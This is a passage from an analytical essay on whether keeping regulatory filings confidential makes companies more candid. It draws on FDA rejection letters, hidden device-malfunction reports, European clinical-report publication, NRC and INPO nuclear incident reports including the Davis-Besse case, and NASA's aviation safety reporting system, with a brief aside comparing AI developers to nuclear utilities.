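Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, objected that the study never established which of the 687 statements mattered to investors or how many of the companies had a legal duty to inform them. A company that omits a request for minor label changes is not misleading anyone. They also called the study advocacy by an agency that wanted to publish the letters. Both are lawyers who represent drug companies, but their point about importance is fair, and the 14% figure is a poor measure of dishonesty. Their objection doesn't account for the omission of higher death rates, or of 13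 requests for new trials, which can take years and cost a great deal of money.

Lurie told Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) that the releases were typically accurate but incomplete. A decade later, the FDA cited the same study when it said that companies "often misrepresent" the agency's reasons. The study is much better evidence of omission than of false statements.

Companies disclosed even less when the FDA refused to begin a review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, examined 103 such letters about applications from 2008 to 2017. Companies announced only 16 of the letters and mentioned 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA had given. Companies with shares traded in the US announced a third of their letters, while private companies announced one of 35. The traded companies disclosed more even though investors might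 react badly, probably because securities law penalizes silence about important events.

In the refuse-to-file study, more than four-fifths of the FDA's reasons for refusing applications concerned scientific or technical deficiencies, often missing information. In about a quarter of the letters, the FDA noted that the company had ignored advice or issues the agency had raised before the application. Confidentiality evidently did not ensure that companies sent everything the FDA needed, though an incomplete application isn't necessarily dishonest, since a company may be in a hurry.

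Secrecy about rejections also put the FDA at a disadvantage. A company could complain publicly that the agency was being arbitrary, and the agency could not respond by releasing its letter. Karst and Torrente acknowledge that this frustrated the agency, and say the frustration may have been justified in some cases. Secrecy hid the FDA's reasons for being strict, whereas the worry in bank supervision is that it lets supervisors hide leniency. This may have left the FDA more exposed to pressure from investors and patients who had heard only the company's account.

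### AveXis and Ranbaxy

The FDA's powers don't always make companies disclose problems promptly. In May 2019, the agency approved Zolgensma, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that can kill infants. Five weeks later, the manufacturer, a Novartis subsidiary called AveXis, told the FDA that someone had manipulated data in its application. The data came from mouse tests comparing the potency of different batches. In a public statement that August, the FDA said AveXis had known about the problem before the approval.

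Novartis said it had learned of the allegations in mid-March and had wanted to investigate before reporting them. It denied delaying the report to protect the approval. The FDA concluded that the manipulated data were a small part of the evidence and that the treatment should stay on the market. It closed the matter in 2020 without fining the company.

AveXis could have reported the allegation confidentially at any time that spring. If it hesitated out of fear, it had more reason to fear a delayed approval than publicity. The FDA's public statement led Novartis to promise to tell the agency within five business days about any credible allegation of false data affecting a pending application. One promise by an embarrassed company isn't strong evidence, but here publicity apparently did more for future candor than secrecy had.

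Ranbaxy, an Indian manufacturer of generic drugs, deceived the FDA for longer. Generic manufacturers have to test stored samples at set intervals to show that their drugs don't degrade. Ranbaxy's US subsidiary admitted in 2013 that reports to the FDA had given false dates for some of these tests. The company claimed to have done them months apart, but staff had done them on the same day or within a few days of each other. The subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million in fines, forfeitures and civil claims.

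The FDA learned of the fraud from Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive who had investigated the company's data and contacted the agency in 2005. The false dates were in annual reports the company filed in 2006 and 2007, after the tip. The FDA blocked imports of more than 30 of Ranbaxy's drugs in 2008, and the guilty plea came five years later.

Ranbaxy's filings were as confidential as any other company's, but its lies were less likely to be detected. The FDA inspected foreign factories much less often than American ones at the time, and it could not tell from a date on a form when a laboratory had really tested a pill. The eventual penalty was large, but a penalty doesn't deter much if it comes eight years after the first tip, and only because an insider spoke up. We can't tell from fraud cases how common such lies are, because we hear only about the ones that were discovered.

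### Device malfunctions the public couldn't see

Medical devices offer a better example of secrecy affecting oversight. Manufacturers must report malfunctions and injuries to the FDA, which puts the reports in a public database that doctors and researchers can search. Starting in the late 1990s, the agency let some manufacturers of certain devices send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead, though deaths still required individual reports. It kept these summaries out of the public database.

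Christina Jewett, a reporter at Kaiser Health News, revealed the extent of the program in March 2019. In 2016, for example, manufacturers had filed 84 reports about surgical staplers in the public database and nearly 10,000 in the hidden one. A former FDA commissioner told Jewett he had known nothing about it. The FDA ended the program within months and released about 5.7 million reports going back to 1999.

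It was reasonable for the agency to ask for summaries, because reading thousands of nearly identical reports one at a time wastes staff time and summaries can make a trend easier to see. But that didn't justify hiding the summaries from the public. A surgeon who searched the public database in 2016 would have concluded that stapler failures were rare.

The FDA had the stapler reports all along and still classed staplers as low-risk devices that needed no review before sale. In 2019, as the news coverage appeared, it warned surgeons about them and proposed stricter rules, which it adopted in 2021. It might have acted anyway, because reports of deaths and serious injuries were also accumulating in its files. But the bank enforcement study found a similar pattern, in which regulators became quicker to act once outsiders could see what they were doing.

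The 5.7 million reports don't show that secrecy made manufacturers more honest. Summaries take less work to file than individual reports, so manufacturers had a reason to use the program even if they didn't care who read their reports. To learn whether confidentiality mattered, researchers would have to compare reports on similar devices inside and outside the program, allowing for the difference in paperwork.

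### Fees, deadlines and capture

Critics of the FDA worry more about money than about secrecy. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees to review their applications, and the fees now provide roughly two-thirds of the budget for its drug program. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the FDA negotiates the terms with industry.

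In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that approvals clustered just before the FDA's review deadlines, and that drugs approved in those weeks were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. This suggests that reviewers under time pressure approved drugs they would otherwise have studied longer. FDA staff disputed the data in letters to the journal, and Carpenter and colleagues defended the association in a larger study in 2012. The association might also arise because some applications are difficult to review for reasons that make later safety problems more likely, and reviewers take until the deadline to finish them.

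The case for fees is that they paid for more reviewers and got useful drugs to patients sooner. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster review had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most 56,000. Companies pay the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the agency earns nothing directly by approving it. But it depends on industry's support when the program comes up for renewal, which gives companies a subtler kind of influence.

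None of this research isolates the effect of secrecy, because the fees and deadlines are public. Secrecy is more directly involved when officials and companies work together in private. The most disputed recent case is Aduhelm, a Biogen drug for Alzheimer's that the FDA approved in 2021 after its outside advisers had voted against it. Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that the agency and Biogen had held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in 12 months, and that the FDA had failed to document some of their contacts properly. An internal FDA review found nothing inappropriate about the collaboration, and the agency defended frequent contact with companies as normal, particularly for diseases with few treatments.

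The candor argument recommends frequent private talks between companies and officials, which may help a company admit weaknesses before it files. But these talks also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials are solving a scientific problem or helping a company argue its case. Keeping a record of each conversation would let an investigator check later, without making the conversation public at the time.

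### Publishing the rejection letters

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing refuse-to-file and complete response letters when the agency issued them. Companies objected that the letters contained confidential business information, and the FDA did not act. Scott Gottlieb, who later ran the agency, supported publication at his confirmation hearing but dropped the idea in office. Josh Morrison, an advocate of publication, writes in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* that Gottlieb later said the problem was "never industry objections" but the staff needed to redact the letters. That explanation doesn't suggest that applicants' candor was a major concern for him.

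On July 10, 2025, the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters. But all of them concerned drugs it had since approved, and most were already on its website, as Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*.

The larger change came that September, when the FDA released 89 unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. It redacted trade secrets and confidential commercial information but not the companies' names. In about two dozen cases, the release seems to have been the first public sign of the application, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA releasing CRLs for unapproved drugs and biologics*. Previously, those companies could have been rejected, fixed the problems and reapplied without anyone outside noticing.

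In April 2026, a law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company to stop publishing letters about unapproved applications, or at least to give companies notice and a chance to object. By then, the database held 127 such letters. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) reports the firm's claim that at least 36 of them revealed applications that nobody had publicly acknowledged, in conflict with the FDA's own regulations. The firm also argued that competitors could use the lessons of expensive research for free, and that bad publicity might cause companies to abandon promising drugs. The arguments Dickos and Butler summarize concern property, fair procedure and investment, and do not include a warning that companies would tell the FDA less.

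The FDA stopped publishing new letters that month. In July, a government spokesperson confirmed to Fierce Biotech that the FDA had "temporarily paused" the policy, and days later the agency posted 14 more letters. They included one from April 23, published after an 11-week delay, and one issued only the day before, judging by the dates in Fierce Biotech and BioSpace. The FDA also planned to propose a rule in October that would give it more discretion to release letters, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. That month the agency restated its commitment to openness in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). But by November 12 it appeared to have paused the letters again, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

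### Did companies start telling the FDA less?

Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, which advises drug companies, made the candor argument plainly at an industry meeting in June 2026. Temkin said that publishing the FDA's complete response letters (CRLs) might hinder discussion between the agency and applicants, according to RAPS's *Expert: FDA's real-time release of CRLs may violate law, hinder discussion with sponsors*. In BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, the regulatory consultant Steven Grossman also predicted that companies would change how they wrote their submissions, and the FDA how it wrote its letters, once they knew the letters would become public. He thought both sides would adapt and forget why the issue had seemed important.

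No study seems to have tested these predictions by late 2026, and it may be too early to do so. A standard review of a new drug takes about a year from submission, so the first companies to file after the September 2025 announcement were only beginning to get decisions when the policy faltered again. Their trials were mostly complete before the policy existed, so they could change little except the wording. Companies also can't be sure whether a future letter will become public, which would make any comparison harder to interpret.

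Companies' public statements show more sign of change. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, told BioSpace that companies now seemed to give more detail about rejections, though Baral had not seen a formal analysis. Before the policy, one company insisted it needed more clarity about what the FDA wanted. Baral later obtained the rejection letter and the minutes of the company's meeting with the agency, which showed that the FDA's position had been clear and consistent. When the FDA rejected a drug from Disc Medicine in February 2026, the company published the letter, and its chief executive said he was proud to be part of the new standard.

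This improvement makes sense even if nobody became more virtuous, because a misleading press release is much riskier when the FDA may post its own account soon afterward. Lawyers at Debevoise warn in *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026) that shareholders could cite any discrepancy in a lawsuit. In Farrell and Gibbons's terms, a company that once told investors and the regulator different things now has to tell both much the same thing.

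BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA's Real-Time CRL Disclosures* argues that investors gain most from the letters, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of their effect on share prices. A useful study would separate the market's reaction to a company's announcement from its reaction to the FDA's letter. If prices moved again when the letter came out, the announcement had probably left out something important. The letters from spring 2026 might help, because the FDA released some of them weeks after the rejection.

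Secrecy would also matter more to candor in a company's meetings with the FDA before it files than in the rejection letters. An applicant has to submit its trial results, but it can choose how openly to discuss its doubts in those meetings. The minutes remain private, and Baral says companies are "completely loath" to release them because even the questions they ask are commercially sensitive. A company could therefore remain just as frank in meetings even if its rejection letters were public. If the FDA published the minutes as well, Temkin's warning would be more plausible.

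### Europe's test with clinical reports

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, disclosed more than the FDA in some respects. It already had to publish its reasons for refusing a drug, as Clinical Research News noted in *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015). Under a policy it adopted in 2014, it also began to publish the clinical reports that companies submit with their applications, including those for refused drugs and withdrawn applications. These reports can run to thousands of pages and contain far more detail than a journal article.

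According to The BMJ, the US industry's trade association opposed the European plans in a 2013 letter, the same year it publicly declared its support for openness in research. Companies also went to court, and in 2020 the EU's highest court rejected the argument that clinical reports should have a general presumption of confidentiality.

The first reports appeared in October 2016. In the policy's first year, the EMA published about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines and accepted about a quarter of the redactions that companies requested on commercial grounds. It suspended most publication in late 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, but made an exception for COVID-19 products. It began a phased restart in September 2023.

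Companies did not stop applying, and there is no clear sign that they sent the EMA less detailed reports, but they did change how they wrote them. Guidance that medical writers published in 2016 explains how to prepare clinical reports with public release in mind, for example by keeping details that could identify patients out of the sections that will be published. A company could use the same techniques to hide unfavorable findings, but the guidance is mainly about protecting patients and reducing redactions.

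Europe is a harder test of the candor argument than the United States in one important respect. Traditionally, the EMA has not routinely received patient-level data, so it has been less able than the FDA to catch a company that presented its results selectively. If publication made applicants less forthcoming, the effect should be easier to find in Europe.

Other features make the test less informative. International rules prescribe what a clinical report must contain, and most companies submit largely the same reports in Europe and the United States. A company that left a failed trial out of its European application would risk contradicting its American one, which the FDA could check against the raw data. European applicants may have stayed honest partly because they were also filing with the FDA, which had more ways to catch them.

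A better study would compare applications that companies filed while publication was suspended with those they filed while it was active, counting how often the EMA had to ask for missing analyses or found undisclosed problems during inspections. Nobody appears to have done this. The EMA has the questions it sent to applicants in both periods, so it could run the study without making any company's answers public.

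## What does nuclear regulation show about reports made in confidence?

An incident at an American nuclear plant often leads to two reports. The operator must report it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which publishes the report, and the industry's safety institute may write a second one that only insiders can read. With drugs, by contrast, the compulsory record was the confidential one. Officials swore in court that secrecy made the nuclear institute's reports franker, and they may have been right about workers' opinions. But the public and private reports largely agreed on the facts of each incident.

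### The public channel

The NRC licenses and inspects reactors, and its correspondence with plant owners about their licenses is public by default. The exceptions largely copy those in FOIA. *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets out the procedure for withholding commercial information. A company must mark each page it wants withheld, note the reason beside the text, and attach an affidavit from a senior manager that specifies the harm publication would cause.

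The rule also requires companies, as far as possible, to put the secret material in a separate document. In practice, they usually file two versions of a technical report, one complete and one with the proprietary passages blanked out. Readers of the public version can at least see where something is missing and ask why.

The NRC can publish even a genuine trade secret if the public's right to understand a decision outweighs the owner's competitive concern. Opponents in a licensing hearing may be able to read withheld material under a protective order. A company can ask for a document back, but not if the NRC has based a decision on it or someone has already requested it under FOIA.

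Operators must also report safety-related events. In 1990 they had 30 days after discovering a reportable event to file a "licensee event report", and these reports were routinely public.

### The private channel

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit to which every US nuclear plant operator belongs. INPO sends teams of experts to inspect each plant roughly every two years and rates what they find. It shares the ratings with the industry's executives but does not publish them. NRC staff can read the inspection reports, but the agency generally doesn't keep copies, so it would have nothing to release in response to a FOIA request.

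INPO also studies incidents. Its analysts interview the workers involved, then write up what happened, the likely causes and what other plants should do. In 1982, INPO agreed to send these reports to the NRC on condition that the agency not share them without INPO's consent. The NRC did keep copies of these, and they became the subject of a lawsuit.

### What evidence was there that secrecy produced candor?

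The Critical Mass Energy Project, a consumer group critical of nuclear power, requested the incident reports in 1984. The NRC refused, citing FOIA's exemption for confidential commercial information. Under a 1974 precedent called *National Parks*, such information was confidential only if its release would probably impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information in the future or substantially harm the competitive position of whoever supplied it. Nobody contended that release would harm INPO's competitive position. The NRC therefore had to argue that release would impair its own ability to obtain information, so the case tested the candor argument unusually directly.

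INPO and the NRC submitted sworn statements from experienced officials. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990) recounts their argument that the reports were valuable because they revealed root causes, which often involved human error. To find those causes, INPO's analysts encouraged plant staff to reflect critically on their own and their colleagues' mistakes. The officials believed that staff would do this less freely if the public could read the results.

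Critical Mass had no witnesses of its own, but it made two good points. First, the public event reports also often revealed human error, and INPO and the NRC conceded that those reports were truthful in what they covered. Second, a worker who admits a mistake has more to fear from an employer than from the public, and the employer already received INPO's reports.

INPO replied that neither employers nor the NRC disciplined anyone because of INPO's reports. If that was true, the workers had something close to immunity as well as confidentiality, and either protection could explain why they talked.

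The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, thought no number of witnesses could settle in advance whether disclosure would make the reports less candid. He ruled for the NRC anyway. INPO had said it would stop volunteering the reports if they became public and would fight any attempt to compel them, and Jackson expected the dispute to turn INPO and the NRC from collaborators into "wary allies".

A panel of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reversed this decision the next year in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991). The panel accepted that secrecy would be justified if the quality of the reports depended on it, but found no evidence that it did. Both sides agreed that INPO would keep writing the reports just as carefully and sending them to its members. The NRC also conceded that it could require plants to hand over their copies. The only remaining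 question was whether workers would say less without secrecy.

The panel dismissed the officials' statements on this question as "self-interested speculations". No ordinary plant worker had testified, and the record did not show whether workers knew who would read what they said. INPO already sent the reports to every US nuclear utility, some foreign ones, an insurer and various suppliers. The panel told the trial court to find out whether limited circulation mattered to the people INPO interviewed.

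It also observed that INPO's reports contained essentially the same objective data as the public event reports. They added candid analysis, much of it from people who did not write the official account. The antidepressant trials were quite different, because failures in the FDA's files were missing from the journals. Legal compulsion seems to have been enough to make the basic facts of nuclear incidents public. If secrecy helped, it was mainly by letting people speculate about who was at fault.

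INPO and the NRC had also given Jackson, under seal, two statements illustrating how the public and private reports of incidents differed. These statements might be the best evidence on the whole question, but Jackson said only that the relationship between the two kinds of report resembled, in some respects, the one between a hospital's patient records and its doctors' private review of a case.

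### A rule that didn't need the evidence

The workers never testified. INPO and the NRC asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) it ruled for them by seven votes to four. Judge James Buckley kept the *National Parks* test for information that firms have to file, but announced a much easier test for information that they volunteer. The government could withhold volunteered information if the firm would not customarily release that kind of information to the public.

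Buckley reasoned that secrecy is meant to keep information reliable when the government compels it, and to keep firms providing it when they do so voluntarily. He called it "a matter of common sense" that breaking a promise of confidentiality would put future cooperation at risk.

That is probably true of most volunteers, but INPO's reports were an odd case to use, because the NRC could have obtained them anyway. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented, mentioned this only in a footnote, although it had been central to her opinion for an earlier panel in 1987. I think it is the strongest objection, because an agency that can demand a document can still get its contents if the writer stops volunteering it. The best answer is that a report written under compulsion might be blander, and the 1991 panel had asked for evidence on that point.

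Ginsburg objected mainly that judges would no longer check whether secrecy was reasonable. A company could make a category of information confidential by keeping it private long enough to establish a custom. Ginsburg cited a manufacturer that had voluntarily given the FDA animal tests and complaint surveys about silicone breast implants. A court had ordered their release under the old test. Ginsburg warned that under the new test, companies would fight harder to keep such material secret, because they do not customarily publish such unflattering information.

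Unlike trade secrecy, a custom-based test can protect information because it is embarrassing, even if competitors could not use it.

Critical Mass also warned that the ruling would invite deals in which an agency gives up a reporting requirement, the industry volunteers the same information, and the public loses access to it. The group alleged that the NRC had already made such a deal, dropping its plan to expand mandatory reporting after INPO offered to run a voluntary system. The court did not decide whether the allegation was true, but replied that FOIA does not require agencies to use their powers in whatever way makes the most information public.

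The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993.

### How *Argus Leader* changed the test

The distinction between compelled and volunteered information lasted until 2019, when the Supreme Court considered a request by the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, for figures on how much each store took in from food stamps. The government had long promised retailers that it would keep these figures private, but the lower courts ordered their release because any competitive harm would not be "substantial".

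In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that order by six votes to three. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "confidential" meant private or secret when Congress passed FOIA, and that the 1974 court had invented the requirement of substantial competitive harm. He cited the 1992 *Critical Mass* decision with approval, but saw no persuasive reason to give the word different meanings for volunteered and compelled information.

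| Period | Test for compelled information | Test for volunteered information |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 to 1992 | Release would impair the government's access to information or cause substantial competitive harm | Same |
| 1992 to 2019 | Same as before | The firm customarily keeps such information private |
| Since 2019 | The firm customarily and actually keeps it private, at least where the government promised secrecy | Same |

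The table describes the law in Washington's federal appeals court until 2019 and nationally since then. The Supreme Court left open whether a firm needs the government's promise. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, would have required some showing of harm. Separately, a 2016 amendment to FOIA lets agencies withhold records only if they foresee harm to an interest that an exemption protects. Lower courts have had to work out what that means for business records.

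Between 1992 and 2019, an agency that wanted to promise strong secrecy had a reason to ask for information instead of demanding it. *Argus Leader* made the candor argument easier to act on, because an agency can now demand a report and still withhold it from the public. It also made the argument harder to test. Neither the firm nor the agency has to prove that publicity would reduce candor, so courts have less reason to collect evidence on that question.

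### What the NRC changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. That November, the agency relied on *Argus Leader* to loosen its rule on withholding information. The Federal Register's *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025) explains that the NRC removed substantial competitive harm from the factors it considers when deciding whether information is confidential. The change took effect immediately and without public comment because the NRC classed it as procedural.

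The NRC expected only to save companies a little paperwork. Companies may now choose not to address competitive harm under that factor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025), a law firm's note to clients. But other parts of the rule still require the affidavit to state the harm specifically and the agency to weigh the public's interest against a "demonstrated concern" about competition. The rule also still requires a rational basis for keeping information private if a company was compelled to submit it, but not if the company volunteered it. That distinction fits *Critical Mass* better than *Argus Leader*. A company that says nothing about harm would therefore be taking a risk.

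According to PolicyRisk's *FOIA Facelift*, the NRC rewrote its FOIA regulations in March 2026, and a company's confidentiality labels now expire after ten years unless the company justifies a longer period. A document presumably isn't published when its label expires, but it should become easier to request.

A month later, the NRC loosened the rules for the hearings it must hold before licensing certain reactors. It removed provisions listing the environmental findings that the presiding officer has to make, according to the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026). Hearings with fewer required findings may leave a thinner public record, though the change doesn't make any documents confidential. These three changes look modest. Finding out whether the public now sees less would require comparing how much text companies asked to withhold, and how often the NRC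 agreed, before and after November 2025.

### Can secrecy take credit for INPO's record?

American reactors became much more reliable after Three Mile Island. Their average output rose from about 56% of capacity in 1980 to 88% in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to less than one by 2000. Operators have fewer emergencies to handle at a plant that rarely breaks down, although high output is not the same as safety.

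*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the regulation scholar Joseph Rees, is the fullest study of INPO's part in this. The title refers to the industry's belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin every company that owned a nuclear plant. Rees describes how INPO used that fear to press individual executives to improve. It revealed the plants' scores at a yearly meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to sit among peers who knew about it and had reason to be angry.

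Confidentiality probably helped INPO's inspectors to be blunt. If a rating could move a company's share price or appear in a lawsuit, its lawyers would want to argue over every sentence. But the pressure Rees describes came from INPO's disclosure to the people whose opinion the chief executives cared about most, who were not close competitors. Most electric utilities then were local monopolies, so a utility in Ohio lost little by admitting a mistake to one in Georgia. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they would have more to lose.

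Rees also describes the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose history suggests that private pressure had limits. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO took its case to the owner's board of directors only after the shutdown, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees thought INPO's influence depended heavily on having the NRC behind it.

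Insurance also put financial pressure on utilities to satisfy INPO. Nuclear utilities buy property insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own jointly. It required its members to belong to INPO, and INPO's ratings affected their premiums, so a bad rating cost a utility money even though the public never saw it. This gave managers a reason to fix problems, but also to hide them from INPO's inspectors.

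We can't tell from the safety trends how much secrecy contributed. Every operator belonged to INPO, so there are no similar American plants outside it to compare. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and published its own plant grades during much of the same period. Operators gained experience, some poor performers closed, and electricity deregulation in the 1990s gave many owners a stronger reason to keep their plants running. INPO probably deserves a good deal of credit, but it could have done much of the same work with public ratings, which nobody has tried.

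### What happened at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant on Lake Erie, near Toledo, Ohio. The water that cools its reactor contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel. In March 2002, during repairs, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole more than six inches deep in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressure at that spot. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

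The NRC had been worried about a related problem. Inspectors had found cracks at other plants in the nozzles, metal tubes that pass through the lid. A badly cracked nozzle could shoot out and let the cooling water escape. In August 2001, the NRC asked the plants at highest risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. The operator of Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to wait until the end of March.

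To get the delay, FirstEnergy had to persuade the NRC that earlier inspections of the lid had been good enough. In 2006 it admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the agency while seeking the delay. FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects, and prosecutors deferred the case against it, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reported that the company had already paid a civil penalty of $5.45 million.

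Prosecutors also charged two former employees and a contractor. One of the employees, Andrew Siemaszko, was the "whistleblower" in the case, according to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC*. Juries later convicted Siemaszko and the other employee and acquitted the contractor. An engineer at another plant could easily conclude that knowing the most about a problem is dangerous.

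The false statements are weak evidence about confidential filing, because FirstEnergy made them in licensing correspondence with the NRC, and such correspondence is public by default. They do show that publicity is not enough to keep a company honest when outsiders can't check its claims, as in this case, where journalists and campaigners couldn't enter the reactor building to inspect the lid.

The confidential channel did not expose the problem either. NRC inspectors later found evidence that the corrosion went back to at least 1998, Nuclear Engineering International reported. INPO's teams visited about every two years, so they had probably been to the plant at least once while the hole was growing. INPO told its members afterward that managers at Davis-Besse had drifted from setting high standards to justifying minimum ones. But INPO does not publish its ratings, so outsiders can't readily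 check whether it noticed that drift in time and graded the plant accordingly. A good rating would mean that its inspectors missed the problem, and a bad one would mean that peer pressure failed to get it fixed.

During a later arbitration with its insurer over the damage, FirstEnergy commissioned an analysis which concluded that the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks. The company had earlier told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the damage took much longer. A sudden hole would presumably have made FirstEnergy look less negligent and helped its claim. The NRC learned about the analysis in February 2007 from its own inspectors at the plant. The analysis may have reflected an honest disagreement between experts, but FirstEnergy had one account on file with its regulator and was using another in private, much as some drug companies told investors one thing and the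 FDA another.

### Why did the NRC let the plant keep running?

By November 21, 2001, NRC staff had drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down by the end of the year. Eight days later, the official in charge of reactor regulation decided that the plant could run until February 16 if it took extra precautions. The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, concluded in December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also found that the agency seemed to require absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance of safety should have been enough.

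The five commissioners who ran the NRC rejected most of this. Their chairman replied for them in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003) that the agency's experts had agreed unanimously that the cracks posed no significant safety concern before mid-February. The later inspection found the cracks within the range the experts had predicted, but they hadn't known about the hole. In Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), another NRC official said the agency would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about it.

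Meserve's defense is fair about the cracks, but it doesn't fully answer the inspector general. GAO found in 2004 that the NRC's estimate of the risk was flawed and too low, and that even this low estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. NRC inspectors had also seen signs of leaks and corrosion without recognizing their importance. Because the agency considered FirstEnergy a good performer, it inspected Davis-Besse less. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2004) objected that a draft of GAO's report lacked balance.

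As in Berlin's model, a regulator that could not find the truth for itself gave a company extra time. But the NRC got no candor in return. It was lenient because it believed a false account, and perhaps also because it sympathized with the company over its finances.

The case also shows that an open agency is not necessarily strict. The NRC publishes far more than bank supervisors do, yet it gave way in a negotiation that outsiders could not follow closely. The commissioners accepted one criticism, that the staff should have documented the reasons for the decision sooner. The NRC sent its written explanation to FirstEnergy on December 3, 2002, a year after it had allowed the delay and nine months after workers found the hole. If it had published its risk estimate in November 2001, outside engineers could have challenged the numbers while the reactor was still running, though they would not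 have known about the hole either.

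## Has any study isolated the effect of confidentiality on honest reporting?

The studies that come closest give mixed results. US pilots and air traffic controllers reported many more incidents once a separate agency took their reports and removed their names. Factories disclosed more violations in states that protected them from fines, but apparently not in states that kept their internal audits secret. Governments gave international nuclear inspectors more intelligence once the inspectors could protect it.

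These cases are more informative than INPO or the 1989 law on bank enforcement orders. Every US plant operator belonged to INPO, so there were no US non-members to compare them with, and the 1989 law left banks' own reports secret. In these cases, though, researchers mostly counted reports, and people can report more without being more honest.

### Aviation changed one protection at a time

In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood air traffic control and their airliner crashed into a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA (2016). The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had heard about the near miss but had no way to warn other airlines.

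The FAA started its own incident reporting program in the spring of 1975. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, recounts that most aviation organizations opposed it. They believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had given it for an earlier study of near collisions. In April 1976, the FAA handed the work to NASA, which had no power to discipline pilots.

NASA forwarded reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. For other reports, an analyst could phone the reporter to clarify details. The analyst then sent back the part of the form with the reporter's name on it and deleted anything else that might identify them. NASA aimed to finish this within 72 hours.

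This was one of three occasions when the FAA changed the protections it offered:

| Episode | What changed | What stayed the same | What happened to reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss program, 1968–71 | The FAA withdrew immunity after about a year | The FAA ran the program | It fell so far that the FAA gave up the program |
| Move to NASA, 1976 | An independent agency received reports and removed names | The FAA promised immunity | It rose about tenfold |
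| Revision of 1979 | The FAA narrowed the immunity | NASA received reports and removed names | It reached 32,000 reports a year by 1997 |

The tenfold figure comes from testimony at a 1979 congressional hearing. Billings, who managed the project, said NASA received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, so the FAA's own program had presumably been getting about 150 a quarter.

The FAA had also promised immunity in 1975, so that promise alone can't explain the increase. But pilots may not have believed it until NASA became involved. *FAA History Lesson* (2008), a blog post that appears to quote an official chronology, says the NASA system was meant to overcome fears that the earlier program would not provide genuine immunity. If the FAA doesn't know who filed a report, it can't use the report to punish anyone. Aviation organizations also began recommending that their members take part, which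 alone might have produced many of the new reports.

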